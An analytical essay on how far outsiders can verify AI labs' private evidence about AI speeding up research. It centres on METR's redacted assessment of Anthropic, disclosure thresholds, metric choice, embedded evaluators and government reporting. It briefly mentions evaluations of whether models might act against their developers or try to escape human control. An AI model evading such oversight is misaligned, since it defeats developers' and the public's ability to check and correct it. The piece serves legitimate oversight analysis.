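Forecasters who condition on no intervention need to say how large an intervention must be to count. OpenAI and Anthropic have already postponed some training, so development is no longer going quite as fast as it could. If Lifland is right that Anthropic's pretraining delay sets progress back by only a few days, forecasters who predict a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 can ignore it. A one-year delay would move most of the probability they assign to 2027 into 2028.

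If Congress banned recursive self-improvement in early 2027, a forecast for that year that was conditional on no ban could not be scored directly. The labs' internal data would then be the best remaining evidence of whether the forecast had been on track, since it would show how quickly the last models before the ban were improving. For an unconditional forecast made today, the chance of a ban matters as much as the models do, and the evidence about that chance comes from polls, elections and committee votes.

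## Whether outsiders can check what labs report

Private data can settle a question for the few people who see it, but everyone else has to decide how far to trust them. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best test of this so far. An outside team studied a large amount of internal data and then had to explain its findings to readers who couldn't see most of it.

### What METR could see and what it could publish

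The assessment's terms let Anthropic redact any non-public information from METR's report. METR could say whether Anthropic had done so and whether the report's findings depended heavily on the redacted material. METR was free to share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

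METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, according to Brinsa, but Anthropic could decline individual requests for data. METR did not endorse the company's reason for the redactions, and it said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". METR took no payment. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

Anthropic had more control over some of METR's earlier work. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, Anthropic could edit the published summary. METR relied mainly on what the company told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. The terms for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) let Anthropic block publication.

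| METR's work, by publication date | Main evidence | Anthropic's power over the text | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 evaluation, September | Company information and a few METR tests | Could edit it | METR approved the final text |
| Review of the misalignment section, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto or redact it | No redactions, minor changes |
| Acceleration assessment, November | Extensive internal data and interviews | Could redact non-public information | Most of the key evidence redacted |

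The October review was about whether AI models might act against their developer's wishes, and it used only one document, so Anthropic had less to redact. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered similar risks at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR states that, apart from the redactions noted in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions. The heavy redactions came when METR studied the speed of research. Evidence about which methods work and how well would help forecasters estimate timelines, but it would also help competitors.

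Readers who see only METR's conclusion can learn less than those who see the full evidence. Suppose, as an invented example, that a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that Anthropic's pace has doubled, and that the full evidence is 20 times as likely if it has doubled as if it hasn't. Seeing that evidence should raise the forecaster's probability to 90%. A forecaster who sees only METR's conclusion has to allow for the chance that METR misread the evidence. If METR would report a doubling 80% of the time when it had happened and 20% of the time when it hadn't, the conclusion should raise the probability to only 63%. Access to the full evidence might help less than this in practice, since METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

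Outsiders will be able to check part of METR's conclusion later. If Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before, its public releases in 2027 should show it, and anyone can test those. Public releases will not show how much of the improvement came from AI.

### Whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold

According to Cotra's summary of Anthropic's safety policy in force since July 2026, acceleration counts as dramatic if the pace reaches twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much, and AI plausibly caused the doubling.

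Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for automated AI R&D among the changes since the previous report.

In the August report, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, although its private central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

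The public wording matched Anthropic's central estimate but concealed how close that estimate was to the threshold. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the estimate was 1.95 and its error was normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3. The chance that the true figure was above 2 would be about 43%. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, which would reduce that chance. Even so, nobody could have guessed from the public sentence that the chance was anywhere near 43%.

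By early November, there were several published positions:

| Source | Position |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report, August | AI had not yet doubled the speed of research |
| Anthropic's share filing | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| METR's review of the risk report, 5 November | Plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed it |
| Cotra, 6 November | Anthropic appears to have crossed it |

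METR's "early warning threshold" is apparently the same threshold. METR and Anthropic disagreed about how fast research was going, not about whether the July models were dangerous.

The filing and Cotra's view are closer than they look. The threshold covers what Anthropic expects as well as what it observes, so a company confident of soon reaching a doubling already meets the pace requirement. The filing says only that this "may" happen. Because investors can sue over a serious omission from a share filing, a company has a reason to mention a threshold it might soon cross.

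### How true figures can mislead

A lab can give readers the wrong idea of its pace even if all its numbers are accurate, for example through its choice of metric. When METR (2026) surveyed people about their use of AI, the median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times. A company could truthfully publish either result. Neither result would show how much faster its models were improving, and neither does the eightfold increase in code at Anthropic.

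The choice of baseline can matter as much. Suppose a lab's capability score rose by 10 points in one year, 18 in the next and 28 in the third.

| Third year compared with | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| The first year | 2.8 times |
| The average of the first two years | 2 times |
| The second year | 1.6 times |

If AI contributed little in the first two years, the fastest earlier rate is 18 points, and this lab has not met a threshold like Anthropic's. If AI was already contributing a lot in the second year, the right comparison is with the first year, and the lab is well past the threshold.

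METR's baseline was an average over about 19 months, while the threshold refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, so a doubling on METR's measure doesn't necessarily meet the threshold. Baselines also change as people repeat a finding. Even Cotra, who works at METR, described the comparison as being with "the previous twelve months".

A lab also chooses what to release. Suppose it has nine equally good estimates of its speed-up, spaced evenly from 1.2 to 2.8, with an average of 2. Readers will see an average of 1.4 if it publishes only the lowest three, and 2.6 if it publishes only the highest three.

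Redacting commercial secrets may make AI's contribution look smaller, even if nobody intends it, because a record of AI discovering a valuable training method is more sensitive than a record of AI failing to find one. Mowshowitz thinks METR was implying that its redacted evidence made a stronger case than the published evidence did. A company might also want its progress to look faster than it is, for example when it is about to sell shares.

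In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the August report for revealing alarming facts that the company didn't have to disclose, but only on the assumption that Anthropic was not "silently omitting the worst of it". Someone would need access to the unpublished material to check that assumption.

### Measurements that every lab could publish

If labs agreed on definitions and baselines in advance, they would have less freedom to choose flattering ones. They could start with the 14 measures that Chan and colleagues proposed in March 2026, or with the three that Anthropic has begun to publish, on automation, oversight and computing power.

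Comparable figures from every large lab would show whether AI was taking over research across the industry or mainly at Anthropic. Figures on computing power would help with the dispute over whether a shortage of experiments will limit the speed-up, especially if labs reported experiments and final training runs separately. Each lab would also have to recalculate its old figures whenever it changed a definition, so that trends were meaningful.

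Common measurements would be less useful for predicting an intelligence explosion, which the CSET workshop concluded might be hard to detect in advance. Labs could also learn to improve a number without changing much else. For example, if regulators worried about AI's share of research, a lab could have employees formally approve each step and count the work as human.

A more basic objection to rushing into audits, made by Cotra (2026) in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is that AI companies do not make standard claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute. An accountant can check a company's profits because there are settled rules for calculating them, but researchers have no settled way of measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. She argues that standards cannot develop while everyone has to rely on judgements whose basis they can't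 see.

Her argument also applies to timelines, because METR's published estimate of the speed-up changed a lot with its statistical assumptions. If more of the evidence were public, other researchers could try different assumptions and explain their choices. They might still disagree, as Narayanan and Anthropic did over Anthropic's published automation figures, but readers could at least see what they disagreed about.

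### Evaluators inside the lab

Some evidence is too sensitive to publish, so an outside evaluator may be the only independent person who can examine it. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have Anthropic equipment and workspace, although Anthropic can still require some redactions.

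Embedded evaluators could address the questions where labs have the greatest advantage over outsiders, including how good the unreleased models are and how much AI is speeding up research. They could also check whether a lab was keeping a promise to slow down, such as Anthropic's 14-day waiting period. Evaluators who stayed for a year or more could record their predictions before each new model was ready, which would show how good their judgement was.

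METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report shows that a careful outsider can find flaws in a lab's argument and add evidence of its own. METR found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one, and that its argument overlooked the possibility of a large speed-up before full automation. METR said it would probably have rejected the report's conclusion based only on the evidence presented there, but it accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Despite METR's access, the review was not comprehensive. The report relied heavily on non-public evidence, and *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) did not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out of the report.

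*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is not truly independent, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

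METR's record is some evidence of its independence. It criticised the February report, and in November it contradicted Anthropic's public position on the threshold. Chan and Huamani report that METR relies on donations and does not accept payment for evaluations. Close ties could still affect subtler decisions, such as which of several plausible interpretations to favour.

The objection that evaluators lack authority is harder to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. METR needed access more than authority for a one-off estimate of the speed-up. An evaluator enforcing a pause needs both, because the company would be most tempted to restrict access when the findings were unwelcome.

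Anthropic could reduce reliance on METR's judgement by giving a second team the same evidence and having both teams write down their estimates before talking to each other. If both found a roughly twofold speed-up and attributed most of it to AI, readers would have more reason to believe the redacted parts. If the second team instead estimated a 1.3-fold speed-up, readers would learn that the evidence was more ambiguous than METR's central estimate suggests. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

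### Reports to governments and subpoenas

California's SB-53 requires large developers to send the state summaries about risks from their internal models, which could alert officials to a dangerous model before its release. But the law exempts the summaries from public-records requests, so forecasters can't read them, and a lab doesn't have to report the pace of its research unless its risk assessment covers it.

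The law also defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer. A future model could therefore be capable of automating research and still not be covered by the required summaries. A definition based on capability would cover it, but someone would have to test the model to find out whether the law applied.

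A congressional committee could get much more with a subpoena, a legal order to hand over documents or testify. It could demand the full METR report, a lab's forecasts for its next models, its release plans and its private estimates of the speed-up. It would receive only what the company had already written down, so it might get an internal argument about AI's contribution but not the experiment that would settle it. The company could also fight the subpoena in court for months, which is a long time if the forecast is for 2027.

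On 27 November, the British House of Commons committee responsible for business and science asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused on 4 December because the information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

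The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne argued that a good reason not to publish the information did not justify withholding it from a committee that would protect it. If Anthropic refuses again, it will need a different argument, such as that the committee might leak the report or that every other parliament would ask for a copy too.

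The remedies would open different questions to different people:

| Remedy | Timeline questions it could help with | Who would see the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Common measurements | Whether AI's share of research is rising at every lab, and how much computing power research gets | Everyone |
| Embedded evaluators | How good unreleased models are, how much AI speeds up research, and whether labs keep promises to slow down | The evaluators |
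| SB-53 summaries | Whether risks from internal models might lead to a pause or new rules | State officials |
| Subpoenas | What a lab privately forecasts and plans | Legislators, and the public if they release it |

Private lab data would not reveal much about how fast other companies will reorganise around AI. A legislature would learn more about that from those companies and from tax and payroll records.

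### Secrecy and security

The case for confidentiality is strongest for methods. If Anthropic published a training technique that made its models three times as efficient, competitors could copy it, and the disclosure would bring forward the dates people were trying to forecast. Even someone who wants more openness because AI is moving too fast has a reason to want such details kept secret.

The case for secrecy is weaker for results than for methods. A competitor that knows a lab's pace has doubled, or that AI caused most of the speedup, still learns little about how to do the same. Results and methods are not always easy to separate, because a striking result can show rivals which kind of research is worth trying. Companies can also change their minds about what is too sensitive to publish. Anthropic published its loss curve in December, a month after METR's heavily redacted report.

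Sharing a lab's secrets with outsiders also creates a security risk, because each additional organisation that holds them is another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed two attacks on its systems. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it considered both attacks near misses and increased its spending on security.

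Evaluators can limit this risk. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Having evaluators work on Anthropic's equipment should also help if the most sensitive data never leaves the company. Similarly, a parliamentary committee could read the METR report in a secure room without taking copies.

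METR has also considered sharing information in tiers, with government bodies, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries seeing more than the public. According to PulseAugur's summary of the proposal, METR is concerned that disclosure rules could discourage developers from looking for risks. A lab that had to report any acceleration it found might similarly stop measuring it. Requiring labs to take particular measurements, whatever the results, would remove that incentive.

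Delayed publication would be another compromise. The longest leads over the public that Shlegeris described were about 7 and 10 months, so much of what Anthropic redacted in November 2026 may have little commercial value by the end of 2027. If the company released it then, researchers could check whether METR had interpreted it well and decide how much to trust its next assessment. But the release would come too late for anyone deciding now whether AI will automate research in 2027.
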